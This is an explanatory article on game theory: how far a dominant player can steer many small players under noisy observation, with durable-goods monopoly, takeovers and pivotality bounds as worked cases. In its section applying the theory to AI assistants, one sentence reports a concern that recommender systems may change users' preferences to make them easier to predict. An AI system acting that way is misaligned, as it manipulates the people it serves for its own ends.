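# How much one dominant player can influence each of many small players in a repeated game

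## The game: one large player, many small players, noisy observation

In game theory, a large player is a participant whose actions affect everyone else's payoff, and a small player is one of many participants who each have little effect on the total. Examples include a government and its taxpayers, a monopolist and its customers, and an online platform and its sellers. When they interact repeatedly, the large player can try to steer the small ones by reacting to what they did earlier. There is a fairly precise mathematical answer to whether this still works when there are millions of small players and the large player sees each of them imperfectly, but it depends on the kind of influence one means.

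### The stage game, repetition and noise

A stage game consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game every period, and each can base its current action on what it has seen so far.

Later sections reuse the following example. In each period, a large player chooses to be generous or harsh, and each of N small players simultaneously chooses to comply or refuse. Every small player gets 10 points if the large player is generous and 0 if it is harsh. A small player who complies loses 1 point. The large player gets 10 points multiplied by the share of small players who comply, and loses 2 points if it is generous.

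A small player scores 1 point more by refusing than by complying, whatever the large player does. The large player scores 2 points more by being harsh than by being generous, whatever the small players do. So if the game is played once, the small players refuse, the large player is harsh, and everyone gets 0, even though the large player would get 8 and each small player 9 if the large player were generous and every small player complied. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which Friedman (2019) describes as one where each player responds best to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct.

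Repetition changes the calculation because players care about later periods. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next period relative to the current one. A stream of 1 point per period forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) points today, or 10 points at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. A player who ignores effects on later periods plays myopically. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) explains that repeating the stage-game equilibrium forever remains an equilibrium, but patience adds many others. Folk theorems state, roughly, that patient enough players can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each player better off than the worst the others can force on it. The outcomes sustained this way can include mutual generosity and compliance.

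The remaining feature of the game is individual noise. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) separates the action a player chooses from an individual outcome, which chance determines independently for each player. What others learn depends only on the outcomes. The action and the outcome may differ because the player slips, which game theorists call a tremble, or because the record is faulty. In the running example the record is faulty, and each small player's choice has a 10% chance in each period of being recorded as its opposite. Everyone can see the record, and everyone sees the large player's action without error.

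### Three routes of influence

Conditional influence means steering a small player by making the large player's later treatment depend on what that player does. It is easiest to see with N = 1. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose the large player is generous after a recorded compliance and harsh after a recorded refusal. A small player who complies has a 90% chance of a generous next period, and one who refuses has a 10% chance. The difference is worth 8 points next period, or 7.2 points today, and complying costs only 1. So the small player complies, against its short-run interest. (The large player has a reason to keep to the rule as well, if the small player would answer any breach of it by refusing forever.)

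Now suppose N grows, the large player must still take the same action toward everybody, and it is generous only after a period in which the record shows all N complying. A small player's choice then matters only when the record shows everyone else complying, which has probability 0.9^(N−1) even if they all do comply. The value of complying therefore falls from 7.2 points to 7.2 × 0.9^(N−1), which is 1.08 points with nineteen small players and 0.97 with twenty. At twenty, a small player gains less by complying than it gives up. A more forgiving rule would keep working at larger N, and if the large player could treat each small player differently, every relationship could again be the N = 1 case.

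In *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky write that a player influences a collective outcome if the player's actions can change its probability, and is pivotal if the change exceeds some threshold. Under the strict rule, each of twenty small players shifts the probability of a generous period by about 11 percentage points. With one hundred small players, this influence falls to about 0.002 percentage points each.

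Common-policy influence affects all the small players at once, through an action or rule that applies to everyone. To show this, suppose we change the example so that complying brings a small player 3 points back in a generous period and nothing back in a harsh one, much as learning to use a service is worthwhile only if the service is good. Complying then nets 2 points under generosity and loses 1 under harshness, so a small player does best to comply whenever it thinks the chance of generosity is above one in three. If everyone expects the large player to be generous, everyone complies, whether N is twenty or twenty million, and the large player needs no record of what any individual did.

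Faingold and Sannikov (2007), in *Reputation Effects and Equilibrium Degeneracy in Continuous-Time Games*, analyze a richer case. A service provider chooses how much to invest in quality, from 0 to 1, and each customer chooses how much of the service to buy, from 0 to 3. The provider sees only average purchases, so no customer needs to consider being rewarded or punished. If customers know that the provider can change its investment at any moment, the only equilibrium is no investment and no purchases. If the provider could bind itself to full investment and customers knew it, each would buy the maximum of 3, and the provider would earn 2 instead of 0. This 2 is its commitment payoff, which is what the large player earns if it can bind itself to an action and the small players respond optimally. Without a binding promise, the provider may still approach this payoff through reputation.

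A common policy influences small players by changing what is in their interest. It cannot make them act against their interest given the policy, whereas conditional influence can make them give up something today.

Informational influence changes a small player's choice by changing what that player believes. With the original payoffs, suppose that complying brings 3 points back in one period out of four, for reasons unrelated to the large player's generosity, and that only the large player knows which periods these are. Without that knowledge, a small player expects 0.75 points back for the 1 point it gives up, so it refuses. If a message from the large player raises its estimate of the chance above one in three, it complies, even though the large player has made no promise or threat. The message has to be believable. If the large player sends it in every period, a small player who understands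 this learns nothing from it and keeps refusing.

*Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (2021) describes a one-to-one version of this. A program plays the expert, a travel agent who repeatedly tries to persuade a customer with messages in ordinary language, and the two have interests that only partly overlap. Many such games can run side by side, so influence through information does not obviously weaken as N rises.

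### When small players are negligible

The simplest way to model a very large population is to assume a continuum, an infinite set of players who each have zero weight. If the large player sees only totals or averages, one small player's choice changes nothing that anyone sees. Celentani and Pesendorfer (1996) conclude in *Reputation in Dynamic Games* that when the same stage game simply repeats, each small player does whatever is best in the current period, since its choice cannot affect how anyone treats it later.

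Small players can still plan far ahead. In a tax example from the same work, a household invests in capital that lasts for many periods only if it expects the government to keep the capital tax low for long enough. But it has no reason to consider how the government will respond to its individual investment.

Real populations are finite, and a finite population without noise behaves quite differently from a continuum. With a million small players and a perfect record, the large player can tell 999,999 compliances from 1,000,000, so it can detect and punish a single refusal. Levine and Pesendorfer (1995), in *When Are Agents Negligible?*, treat this difference as a paradox, because one would expect a very large finite population to resemble an infinite one. They found that it disappears when players observe each other's actions with noise, provided the total amount of noise does not vanish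 too quickly as the population grows. For example, if a million small players all comply and each record has a 10% chance of error, the record shows about 100,000 refusals, give or take 300 or so from period to period, so one real refusal would not be noticeable.

Sugaya and Wolitzky make the same point with a group whose members see only one binary signal each period, which shows whether anyone failed to cooperate. Without noise, a single failure changes the signal, so every member is pivotal and the patience that cooperation requires does not depend on the size of the group. Once each member trembles with some fixed probability, the chance that any given member is pivotal for the signals over a fixed number of periods goes to zero as the group grows, and one such signal per period can no longer support cooperation at a fixed discount factor.

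Both of these cases rely on a count or a summary, but many large players have more detailed records. Small players are anonymous when the large player observes only their total or average, and identifiable (or nonanonymous) when it observes them one by one. For example, a market price reveals only the combined output of many sellers, while the rating systems of eBay and Airbnb attach a separate signal to each participant. "Anonymous" also has a second meaning in this literature. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, call a game anonymous when a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others took each action. This condition concerns only payoffs, so a large player in such a game could still observe each small player individually.

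When small players are identifiable, the large player knows whom to blame, which seems to make them much harder to dismiss, but this knowledge is not enough if the large player has only one response for everybody, as the strict rule with twenty players suggests. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) proves a general result of this kind for identifiable small players, assuming that there is noise and that the number of actions the large player controls stays bounded as the population grows.

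In these theorems, "negligible" describes how little a small player can do to change the large player's conduct. It does not directly describe how much the large player can influence the small ones. Conditional influence fails when small players are negligible, because a player who cannot change the large player's conduct has no reason to behave well for fear of its reaction. The other two routes of influence remain available. In Faingold and Sannikov's model, the customers are negligible in the strictest sense, since they form a continuum that the provider observes only on average. A believed commitment to quality still raises their purchases from zero to the maximum.

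### How far an AI system fits the game

Economists built this theory for governments, monopolists and cartels, and applying it to a dominant AI system is an inference. The theory fits in several ways. A widely used assistant has very many users, and accounts make them identifiable. Memory allows its treatment of a user to depend on earlier conversations, and it infers what a user is doing from text, with errors. A change in its general behaviour can reach all users at once. The fit is more doubtful in other ways, first because users may not reason strategically. Friedman calls the assumptions behind Nash equilibrium unrealistic in many contexts, and the economist Glenn Ellison, whom Sugaya and Wolitzky quote, thought it "fairly implausible" that everyone in a large population is rational and knows the others' strategies. A user who never considers how the assistant will treat her next month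 will not respond to a threat about next month, although its rewards may still shape her habits in ways the game does not describe. It is also unclear who the large player is, since the company that operates a model and the model itself may have different goals. Finally, the game holds preferences fixed, but *Artificial Influence* (2023) reports a concern that recommender systems may have an incentive to change users' preferences to make them easier to predict. The evidence was a simulation by a group at Berkeley, and it remained unclear whether the effect occurs in practice. If it does, the system is changing the payoffs themselves, which none of the three routes fully covers.

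Anyone judging a particular case, whether a tax office or an AI system, has to answer these questions, in roughly this order:

1. Who is the large player, and what does it want from a small player that the small player would not do anyway?
2. What does it observe about each small player, and how often is the observation wrong?
3. How much does one small player's observed outcome change the probability of the large player's response?
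4. Is that change, multiplied by what is at stake and discounted for delay, worth more than the cost of complying? Is it still worth more when N is ten or a thousand times larger?
5. Does the large player have one response for everybody, or can it treat each small player separately? If it can, questions 3 and 4 have to be asked again for each relationship on its own.
6. What do the small players expect of the policy that applies to all of them, and what is their best choice given that policy?
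7. Which of the beliefs behind their choices come from the large player, and could they find out if those beliefs were false?

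## Checking whether a single small player can be noticed

A large player can reward or punish a small player only for something it notices. Without noise, it can notice a single deviation in any finite population, but never in a continuum. Marchesiani (2022), in *The Essentiality of Money in a Trading Post Economy with Random Matching*, points out that in the finite case a slight change in a price or in total demand reveals that someone has deviated, so others can react even if nobody knows who it was. Levine and Pesendorfer showed that this difference between finite populations and a continuum arises generally in a simple strategic setting. They noted that it had recently drawn attention in the economics of durable-goods monopoly, corporate takeovers, and government promises about future policy.

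### A monopolist with three buyers

A durable good is something people buy once and keep. Suppose a seller can produce such a good at no cost and faces three buyers, who value it at 100, 30 and 10 points. Everyone knows these values and sees every purchase. Each period, the seller posts one price and each remaining buyer accepts or waits. There is no limit on the number of periods, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the seller had to commit to a single price, the best would be 100, which earns 100 points. A price of 30 would earn 60, and a price of 10 would earn 30.

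Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, found that a patient seller can do much better. In each period she sets the price at the highest value among the remaining buyers, and each buyer accepts any price up to their own value. The price is 100, then 30, then 10. Her revenue, discounted to the first period, is 100 + 29.7 + 9.8 = 139.5 points, out of a possible 140. Economists call this the Pacman strategy because the seller eats her way down the demand curve.

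The 100-point buyer gains nothing by waiting. If they refuse, the same three buyers are there in the next period and the price is 100 again. The seller has no reason to cut the price either. At a price of 30, she would sell two units at once and the third a period later, for 69.9 points in total. If one offer at 100 is refused, she loses only about 1.4 points from the delay, as long as she expects the buyer to accept the next one. This is conditional influence with a single price for everybody, and it works because one person's refusal is enough to keep the price high.

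If each buyer is replaced with a continuum of identical buyers of the same total weight, one 100-point buyer can wait without changing the share of buyers who have purchased. The price still falls on schedule, and that buyer pays less, so each buyer considers only how soon the price will fall. The 10-point buyers will eventually get a price of 10. A 30-point buyer who expects that price next period can gain 20 points by waiting, which is worth 19.8 today, and will therefore pay at most 10.2 now. A 100-point buyer who expects 10.2 next period will pay at most about 11.1. The seller can slow the price's fall a little by selling to part of a group at a time, but she gains less from this the more often she can change the price.

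Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a durable-goods monopolist who cannot commit to future prices would have to sell at the competitive price almost at once. According to Montez (2013), *Inefficient Sales Delays by a Durable-Good Monopoly*, Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson confirmed this in 1986 for a continuum of buyers. As the time between offers approaches zero, the opening price converges to the lowest value any buyer places on the good. In the example, that value is 10, so the seller's revenue falls to 30 points. If some buyers valued the good at barely more than it costs to make, the price would fall to cost and the profit would disappear. For that case, however, Ausubel and Deneckere later found other equilibria with profits up to the ordinary monopoly level.

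The seller therefore earns 30 or 139.5 points from the same demand, depending on whether the seller can adjust the next price in response to one buyer. The gap can also widen as the number of buyers grows. *Bounds on the Profitability of a Durable Good Monopolist* (Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta, 2014) gives an example in which the first buyer values the good at 1, the second at 1/2, the third at 1/3, and so on. No single price can earn more than 1, however many buyers there are. A sufficiently patient seller using the Pacman strategy earns about 7.5 with a thousand buyers and about 14.4 with a million.

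### How far the seller's power goes

To do this, a seller needs to know what a refusal means, in addition to having good records. In the example, she recognizes a refusal at 100 as a bluff because she knows that a 100-point buyer is in the market. Berbeglia and colleagues report a 2001 result by Cason and Sharma for two buyers whose values may be high or low, where the seller does not know exactly which. The only equilibrium is then the one Coase described, and the first price equals the low value. The seller can still see who bought, but she can't tell a buyer who is holding out from one who would never pay the high price.

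The threat also has to be credible, and a large number of low-value buyers can undermine it even when observation is perfect. Montez studies two high-value buyers and some number of low-value ones, who might value the good at 100 and 20 respectively. When the seller holds out for a high price from the last high-value buyer, she also delays her sales to all the low-value buyers. Montez shows that Pacman is the only equilibrium if the low-value buyers' values add up to less than the difference between the two values. That difference is 80 here, so there can be at most three low-value buyers. With five, Pacman is still an equilibrium, but there is also one in which the seller opens at 20.8 and both high-value buyers accept. Equilibrium revenue for a very patient seller can then be anything from 140 to 300.

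With five low-value buyers, a stranger outcome is also possible. The seller holds the price at, say, 25 until one of the two high-value buyers purchases, then drops it to 20 for everyone else. Each high-value buyer would like the other to go first, so they stall even though the seller notices each purchase. By Montez's formula, each has about a 15% chance of buying in each period, so the first purchase takes between three and four periods on average. Montez offers this as an explanation for price cuts whose timing nobody can predict, such as the $200 that Apple took off the iPhone in September 2007.

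von der Fehr and Kuhn (1995), in *Coase versus Pacman*, looked for what decides between the two outcomes, and their answer has to do with the size of each side's smallest move. When the number of buyers is finite, a single purchase has a large effect on the seller, and a patient seller gets the Pacman outcome. (Montez adds that this outcome is unique when each buyer's value is large relative to the combined value of everyone below them.) If instead the buyers form a continuum and prices come in a smallest unit, such as a cent, it is the seller who cannot make a small move, and patient buyers get the Coase outcome. With finitely many buyers and finitely many prices, a wide range of outcomes is possible.

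The Pacman result also relies on a market with no closing date. With a known last period, Berbeglia and colleagues prove that the seller earns at least as much as with the best single price but never more than twice as much, provided that higher-value buyers purchase no later than lower-value ones. In their example, four buyers value the good at 100, 85, 80 and 50, and there are two periods. The best single price is 80, which earns 240. With two periods, the seller can sell to the top two buyers at 80 and then to the other two at 50, for a total of 260. The buyer who values the good at 85 accepts the price of 80 because, if they waited, the seller would face buyers worth 85, 80 and 50 in the last period and would charge 80 again. Noticing a single buyer therefore earns the seller 20 more than the best single price, but the total is still 55 less than the buyers' combined value of 315.

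Coase's side of the comparison also has limits. *Coasian Dynamics with Set-Valued Allocative Efficiency* (2025) argues that a seller's competition with her own future self, the "Coasian dynamics" of the title, determines the outcome only where each type of buyer has one efficient outcome, namely immediate trade. The paper studies information goods, for which there may be several efficient outcomes.

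### Shareholders and taxpayers

Takeovers have the same structure. Suppose 100 shareholders each own one share of a company. A share is worth 10 points now and would be worth 20 under a raider, an outside buyer who would run the company better. The raider needs 51 shares and offers 15 for each. Grossman and Hart argued in 1980 that such an offer fails if every shareholder is too small to affect the result. If shareholders expected the offer to succeed, each would keep their share to get the full 20, so nobody would sell. The raider would have to offer 20 and would earn nothing.

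Bagnoli and Lipman (1985), in *Successful Takeovers without Exclusion*, replied that with any finite number of shareholders, somebody must be pivotal. If exactly 51 holders sell, each knows that holding back would make the bid fail and leave them with a share worth 10, so they accept 15. The raider gains 5 points per share, or 255 in total. He gains more by offering slightly over 10 points per share on the condition that all 100 holders sell. Any one holder can then make the bid fail, and the raider takes almost the entire gain of 1,000 points. In this model, the bid works equally well with a million holders.

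An outcome that requires every holder to accept breaks down if holders occasionally forget to answer. If each holder independently fails to answer 1% of the time, 100 holders all accept about 37% of the time, and 1,000 holders all accept about once in 23,000 attempts. Bagnoli and Lipman consider shareholders who randomize between selling and keeping, which has a similar effect, though they do not model forgetting. The raider's expected profit is then proportional to the probability that exactly the required number of shares is sold. In the company with 100 shares, that probability is at most about 8%, and the raider expects about 41 of the possible 1,000 points, or 4% of the gain. In a company with 10,000 shares and 5,100 needed, the probability is about 0.8%, and he expects 0.4% of the gain.

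Because the larger company is worth a hundred times as much, the raider's profit in points still rises, to about 407. Bagnoli and Lipman conclude from calculations like this that the continuum is a poor approximation even for very large companies. They have a point about whether the raider can make money. But the pressure on one shareholder depends on the probability of being pivotal, which goes to zero in this equilibrium.

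A government may promise a low tax on capital to encourage investment and then gain by breaking the promise once the capital exists, a problem known as time consistency. Suppose there are 10,000 households, and the government sets a rate of 10% if all of them invest and 60% if even one does not. Suppose also that it has a reason to follow this rule, such as its standing with households in later years. Without noise, each household's decision moves everyone's rate by 50 percentage points, so a household may invest in a project that is not worthwhile on its own merits, just to protect the rest of its capital. If each investment has a 1% chance of failing by accident, independently of the others, the rate is practically always 60%. A household then has no reason to consider the rule and can only compare the project's return with the tax it expects.

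### One bit for a whole group

Most of these threats depend only on whether everyone did what they were supposed to do. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, which has no large player, the group learns only this one bit after each period. Each member earns the share of members who cooperate, minus 0.3 points if they cooperate themselves. If the group has at least four members, each does best in a single period by defecting.

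Suppose the members all cooperate until the bit shows a defection and then defect forever. Cooperating earns 0.7 points per period. Defecting earns slightly less than 1 point once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.3, earning 0.7 points every period is worth exactly 1 point in total, so cooperating is better than defecting. Members therefore need only a little patience to sustain cooperation, however large the group is.

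Suppose each member defects by mistake 1% of the time. If everyone intends to cooperate, the bit shows no defection in 90% of periods with ten members, in 37% with a hundred, and in 0.004% with a thousand. In the group of a thousand, the bit therefore shows a defection in nearly every period, whatever any one member does. If the bit instead shows whether more than ten of the thousand members defected, each member's choice changes it with a probability of about 12%. With a million members, that probability is only about 0.4%, even with the best cutoff.

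Looking for patterns over several periods doesn't help the group either, because one member's influence on any fixed number of bits still vanishes as the group grows, and discounting gives later bits little weight. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that, at a given level of patience, the number of bits a group needs to keep cooperating grows in proportion to its size.

### How fast the noise may shrink

Noise can shrink as the population grows and still hide individuals. In the 1992 version of their paper, Levine and Pesendorfer require the aggregate noise to disappear as the number of players increases, but not too rapidly. It has to disappear because a large player facing a continuum sees the average exactly, and if the noise persisted, the finite games would approach a different game. Marchesiani explains that their noise vanishes more slowly than 1/N. One person out of N can move an average by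 at most 1/N, so the noise eventually far exceeds any one person's effect.

Independent errors meet this condition easily, because the typical error in an average of N independent records shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With a 10% chance of error in each record, the figures are:

| Small players | Most that one refusal can change the recorded share | Typical error in the recorded share | Error relative to one refusal |
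|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 3 times |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 30 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 300 times |

In a population of a million, the large player knows almost exactly what share of people comply, but cannot tell from that share alone whether a particular person does.

The condition fails if the individual records improve fast enough as the number of small players grows. Suppose the chance of an error in each record is one in a thousand with 100 small players and one in ten million with a million. The expected number of errors per period is then 0.1 in both cases. In about nine periods out of ten, every record is correct, so one refusal stands out at either size. Organizations often get better at measurement as they grow, so the error rate needs checking again at the larger size. However, improving from one in a thousand to one in ten million would be hard for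 any system that deals with people.

Noise can also be absent where it would matter. In Marchesiani's model, people trade in pairs and can then visit a central market, where they see the price with error. He constructs an equilibrium in which nobody produces or trades in the central market unless somebody has deviated. There is then normally no noisy price to misread, and any activity there is a sign of a deviation. Leaving the market idle loses nothing, because there are no gains from trading in it. Sugaya and Wolitzky rule this out by assuming that every individual outcome has at least some minimum probability whatever the player does, so that anything a deviator might cause could also have happened by accident. A large player who wants to detect deviations will therefore look for outcomes that almost never happen by accident. For example, an employer worried about leaks might watch for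 logins from a competitor's office rather than for low output.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Applying these results requires finding out which errors are independent across people and which are shared. For example, an electricity company may want households to use less power in the evening. A faulty meter in one house, or a guest who runs the oven, causes an error unrelated to the neighbours' errors. But a heatwave changes everyone's consumption at once, and a mistake in the billing software may distort every reading on the same day.

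If the company sees only total consumption, the source of the error matters little. A heatwave that unpredictably shifts the total by a few percent hides the consumption of one household among a million, and so would a large enough sum of independent errors.

If the company reads each meter separately, a household can no longer hide behind the heatwave, because the company can compare it with the houses around it. Only errors that are independent across households matter here, since even a drastic shared error may conceal nothing. Suppose the software reverses every record on a certain day, so that each household that saved power appears as one that did not. If all but one of a million households saved power, the records show 999,999 that did not and one that did, so the company can still see which household acted differently.

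The same distinction would apply to an AI assistant that infers from text what its users are doing, although this is an inference that goes beyond these models. If a user phrases a request ambiguously or lets a relative use the account, the resulting error affects only that user. But if a new version of the assistant misreads a common phrase, the error affects everyone who uses the phrase, and the company running the assistant could find and remove the error by comparing users.

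An audit can distinguish independent errors from shared ones. Suppose the electricity company checks 1,000 randomly chosen records a day against what the households did and finds an error rate of 10% over the year. If the errors are independent, the rate should be between about 8% and 12% on most days. If it is usually near 1% but jumps to 99% on one day in eleven, the yearly average is still about 10%, but almost all of the errors come from days when something reversed every record. The company can identify those days and correct the records, which leaves an error rate of about 1% and makes a single household easier to notice than the yearly average suggests. The comparison is worth repeating by region, meter type and software version, because errors can be shared within any of these groups without showing up in the daily figures.

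## Bounding how much one small player can change the large player's response

Fudenberg and colleagues proved that when small players are identifiable, the set of equilibria converges, as the number of small players grows, to that of the game with a continuum of small players. The result holds if the large player observes the small players with noise and the number of actions it controls stays bounded.

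Convergence means roughly that, when N is large, every equilibrium outcome is close to an equilibrium outcome of the continuum game. In the running example, the continuum game has only one equilibrium outcome, the same as when the game is played once, in which everyone refuses and the large player is harsh. The theorem therefore implies that, at a fixed discount factor, cooperation disappears once there are enough small players, even though the record lists each of them by name.

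The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give the number of small players that is enough. A short variance calculation gives actual numbers and shows why the theorem needs its two conditions.

### The variance bound

Consider the record of a single period. Let x_i be 1 if it shows a refusal by small player i and 0 if it shows compliance, and let p_i be the probability that x_i is 1. With a 10% error rate, p_i is 0.1 for a player who complies and 0.9 for one who refuses. The large player follows some rule, and f is the probability of "harsh" that this rule assigns to each possible record. The rule can be as complicated as the large player likes, and it can treat some names differently from others. The influence of player i's recorded outcome is

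J_i = E[f | x_i = 1] − E[f | x_i = 0],

where E stands for the expected value. J_i is how much a recorded refusal by player i raises the chance of harshness, averaged over everything the record might show about the others. It is 1 if harshness follows exactly when the record shows a refusal by player i, and 0 if the rule ignores player i.

Now compare f with a simpler function that just adds up the separate effects:

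g = E[f] + J_1(x_1 − p_1) + J_2(x_2 − p_2) + … + J_N(x_N − p_N).

The outcomes are independent, so the variance of g is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)J_i² over all the small players. The covariance of f with x_i is p_i(1 − p_i)J_i, and the covariance of g with x_i is the same. The remainder f − g is therefore uncorrelated with every x_i, and so with g. This means that the variance of f equals the variance of g plus the variance of the remainder, which cannot be negative. Hence

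Σ p_i(1 − p_i)J_i² ≤ Var(f) ≤ 1/4.

The last step holds because f is a probability. A quantity between 0 and 1 has its largest variance, 1/4, when it is 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

With 10% errors, p_i(1 − p_i) is at least 0.09 for every player, including players who choose at random. The sum of the J_i² is therefore at most 0.25/0.09, or about 2.78. Each player whose J_i is 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this sum, so there can be at most 277 such players, however large N is. The average size of J_i is at most √(2.78/N), which is 0.053 for a thousand small players and 0.0017 for a million.

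In the running example, a small player loses 1 point by complying and gains 7.2 points in return if the large player's response depends on that player's record alone. In general the gain is 7.2 × J_i points, so J_i must be at least 0.139 for the gain to cover the loss. At most 144 players can reach that level, so a large player that responds only to the previous period's record can give at most 144 small players a reason to comply, however large the population is.

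The strict rule, which required a perfect record, failed with twenty small players. A more forgiving rule gets much closer to the limit. If there are 89 small players and the large player is harsh whenever the record shows nine or more refusals, each player's J_i is 0.140, which is just enough. However, even when every small player complies, errors produce nine or more refusals in about half of all periods, so the large player is harsh about half the time.

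The large player would prefer a threat that it seldom has to carry out, but such a threat works on far fewer small players. If the large player is harsh with overall probability m, the variance of f is at most m(1 − m). When it is harsh in only 1% of periods, this bound is 0.0099 instead of its maximum of 0.25, and at most five small players can have a J_i of 0.139.

### Majority rule as a check

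Suppose each small player complies half the time, so that every p_i is 1/2, and the large player is harsh if more than half of the records show a refusal. With an odd number of small players, J_i is the probability that the others split evenly. For 101 players this is 0.080, and the bound on the average is 1/√101, or 0.0995. As N grows, J_i approaches 0.80/√N, so the bound of 1/√N is about 25% above the actual value.

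When every p_i is 1/2, the bound allows up to 100 pivotal players, meaning players with a J_i of at least 0.1. Majority rule makes 63 players pivotal, but with 65 players each player's J_i falls just below 0.1. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky showed that no other rule makes more players pivotal. In their general setting, influence is greatest when all players' signals have the same distribution and a simple majority decides. From this they derived a tight bound on the number of pivotal players, which does not depend on N, and a tight bound on average influence.

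They applied the result to public goods, which George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite had studied in 1990. Suppose a city of 10,000 residents asks each of them whether they would use a new bridge, and charges those who say yes. Each resident has an independent 10% chance of having no use for it, and everyone else values it at 100 points. The bridge costs 10 points per resident, so it is worth nine times its price. A resident who would use it can still say no to avoid the charge, but this may make the bridge less likely. The expected loss to that resident is 100 × J_i points, and the average J_i is at most 0.017. The city can therefore raise less than 2 points per resident if it relies on truthful answers. The randomness here comes from people's tastes, so the bound applies even if the records are perfect. It only requires that the city cannot predict each answer.

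J_i also differs from the chance of casting the deciding vote. *The Player's Effect* (Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difference with a rule that depends on whether a count is odd or even. If the large player is harsh whenever the number of recorded refusals is odd, changing any one record always changes the response. But a small player who does not know the other records cannot tell in which direction. If the others are as likely to produce an odd number as an even one, J_i is zero. With 10% errors and twenty players who all comply, J_i is about 0.014, too little to motivate anyone. The small player's decision depends on J_i because the player has to choose before the record exists.

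### More actions and more periods

Suppose the large player has K actions and today's record can affect its next T responses. Those responses can form K^T different sequences, so their mutual information with anything, including the small players' outcomes, is at most T ln K nats. Mutual information measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.

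When those outcomes are independent, the sum of the information that the responses carry about each player is at most the information they carry about all the players together. Sugaya and Wolitzky use this inequality in their proof and note that the sum can be smaller. For example, knowing whether two fair coin tosses match gives no information about either toss alone, but one bit about the pair. The average information per small player is therefore at most (T ln K)/N.

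A little information about a player means that the player has little influence. Let J_i now be the largest change that player i's recorded outcome can make in the probability of any set of response sequences, such as "harsh at least three times in the next ten periods". By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, the responses carry at least 2p_i(1 − p_i)J_i² nats about player i. It follows that

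Σ 2p_i(1 − p_i)J_i² ≤ T ln K.

With 10% errors, the sum of the J_i² is at most 5.56 × T ln K. For two actions and one period, this bound is 3.85, slightly weaker than the 2.78 from the variance calculation. For ten actions and ten periods, it is 128, which limits the average J_i to 0.36 with a thousand small players and 0.011 with a million. The extra actions and periods can raise the average influence, but a population about 46 times as large offsets the increase. How many later periods count depends on how patient the small players are.

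### How earlier results relied on anonymity

Economists first proved results of this kind for games without a large player, in which participants affect one another through something like a market price. Edward Green's 1980 paper on price-taking in large markets considered only trigger strategies, as Pai and colleagues point out. Under a trigger strategy, players cooperate until they see a bad signal and then punish everyone. In 1990, Hamid Sabourian studied games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and an anonymous aggregate outcome, and showed that long-run players behave myopically in every equilibrium.

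Both authors assumed anonymity, and Sugaya and Wolitzky add that both imposed a continuity condition, under which a small change in the distribution of actions can cause only a small change in the distribution of signals. One player among a million can change the share of players who take a given action by at most one in a million, so under these assumptions no single player can change the distribution of signals by much.

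The argument fails if the large player's rule can depend on names. For example, the large player could watch only Maria. If she changes her behaviour, the shares in the population barely move, but the response changes completely. Even then, not everyone can be in Maria's position, and the limit on pivotal players caps how many can.

Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (1998), in *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games*, used this idea to extend Sabourian's results to games where the aggregate outcome may depend on who did what, and where players may react to signals about particular people. They also found that Green's and Sabourian's results depend on limits on the number of pivotal players, which gave them a simpler proof. Dropping anonymity makes the results apply to many more situations. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023) calls anonymity "a very restrictive assumption" because it rules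 out rewards and punishments for particular players.

### What happens when an assumption fails

The bound weakens as the records become more accurate, because p_i(1 − p_i) shrinks. For small players who all comply, or all refuse, the figures for two actions and one period are:

| Error rate of each record | Most players with J_i of 0.1 or more | Highest average J_i, 1,000 players | Highest average J_i, 1,000,000 players |
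|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 277 | 0.053 | 0.0017 |
| 1% | 2,525 | 0.16 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1% | 25,025 | 0.50 | 0.016 |

With no errors, the bound allows a J_i of 1 for every small player, and the strict rule achieves this. At any fixed error rate, the average J_i goes to zero as N grows, but a large player that makes its records ten times as accurate can influence about ten times as many small players to the same degree.

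This dependence on the error rate reflects more than a weakness of the calculation. Gradwohl and colleagues repeat an example from Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky in which each of N players votes with probability p and otherwise abstains. Those who vote are equally likely to choose either side, and the majority of votes cast decides. With 1,000 players and p = 0.1, about 100 people vote each time. Each voter then has roughly as much influence as a member of an electorate of 100, and all 1,000 players have this influence whenever they vote. Rare outcomes can therefore have more influence than common ones.

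The independence of the errors matters as much as their frequency. If the electricity company's only errors come from a software fault that reverses every record on one day in ten, each record is wrong 10% of the time, but the bound does not limit any household's influence. Every household has an influence of 1 under a rule that is harsh whenever one record differs from all the rest. If each record also has its own independent 1% chance of error, the second row of the table applies. The error rate to use in the bound is the rate that remains after removing errors the records share.

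The variance calculation still works under a milder kind of dependence, where each pair of outcomes is independent, because it uses only the covariances of pairs. Gradwohl and colleagues proved a limit on the number of pivotal players under this weaker condition, and pointed out that the limit fails if everyone always has the same signal. In that case the formula for J_i gives 1 for every player whose signal predicts the response, even a player with no effect on it. Becker (2011), in *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players*, proved a stronger version of the limit by decomposing the variance, as above. His bound is weaker than Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's, but theirs requires full independence.

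Errors may also be correlated within groups but independent between them, as when a family shares one account. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that their information limit still holds in this case if it is multiplied by the group size. With groups of four, the limit on average influence doubles, because influence varies with the square root of information. If the whole population is one group, the limit no longer falls as N grows.

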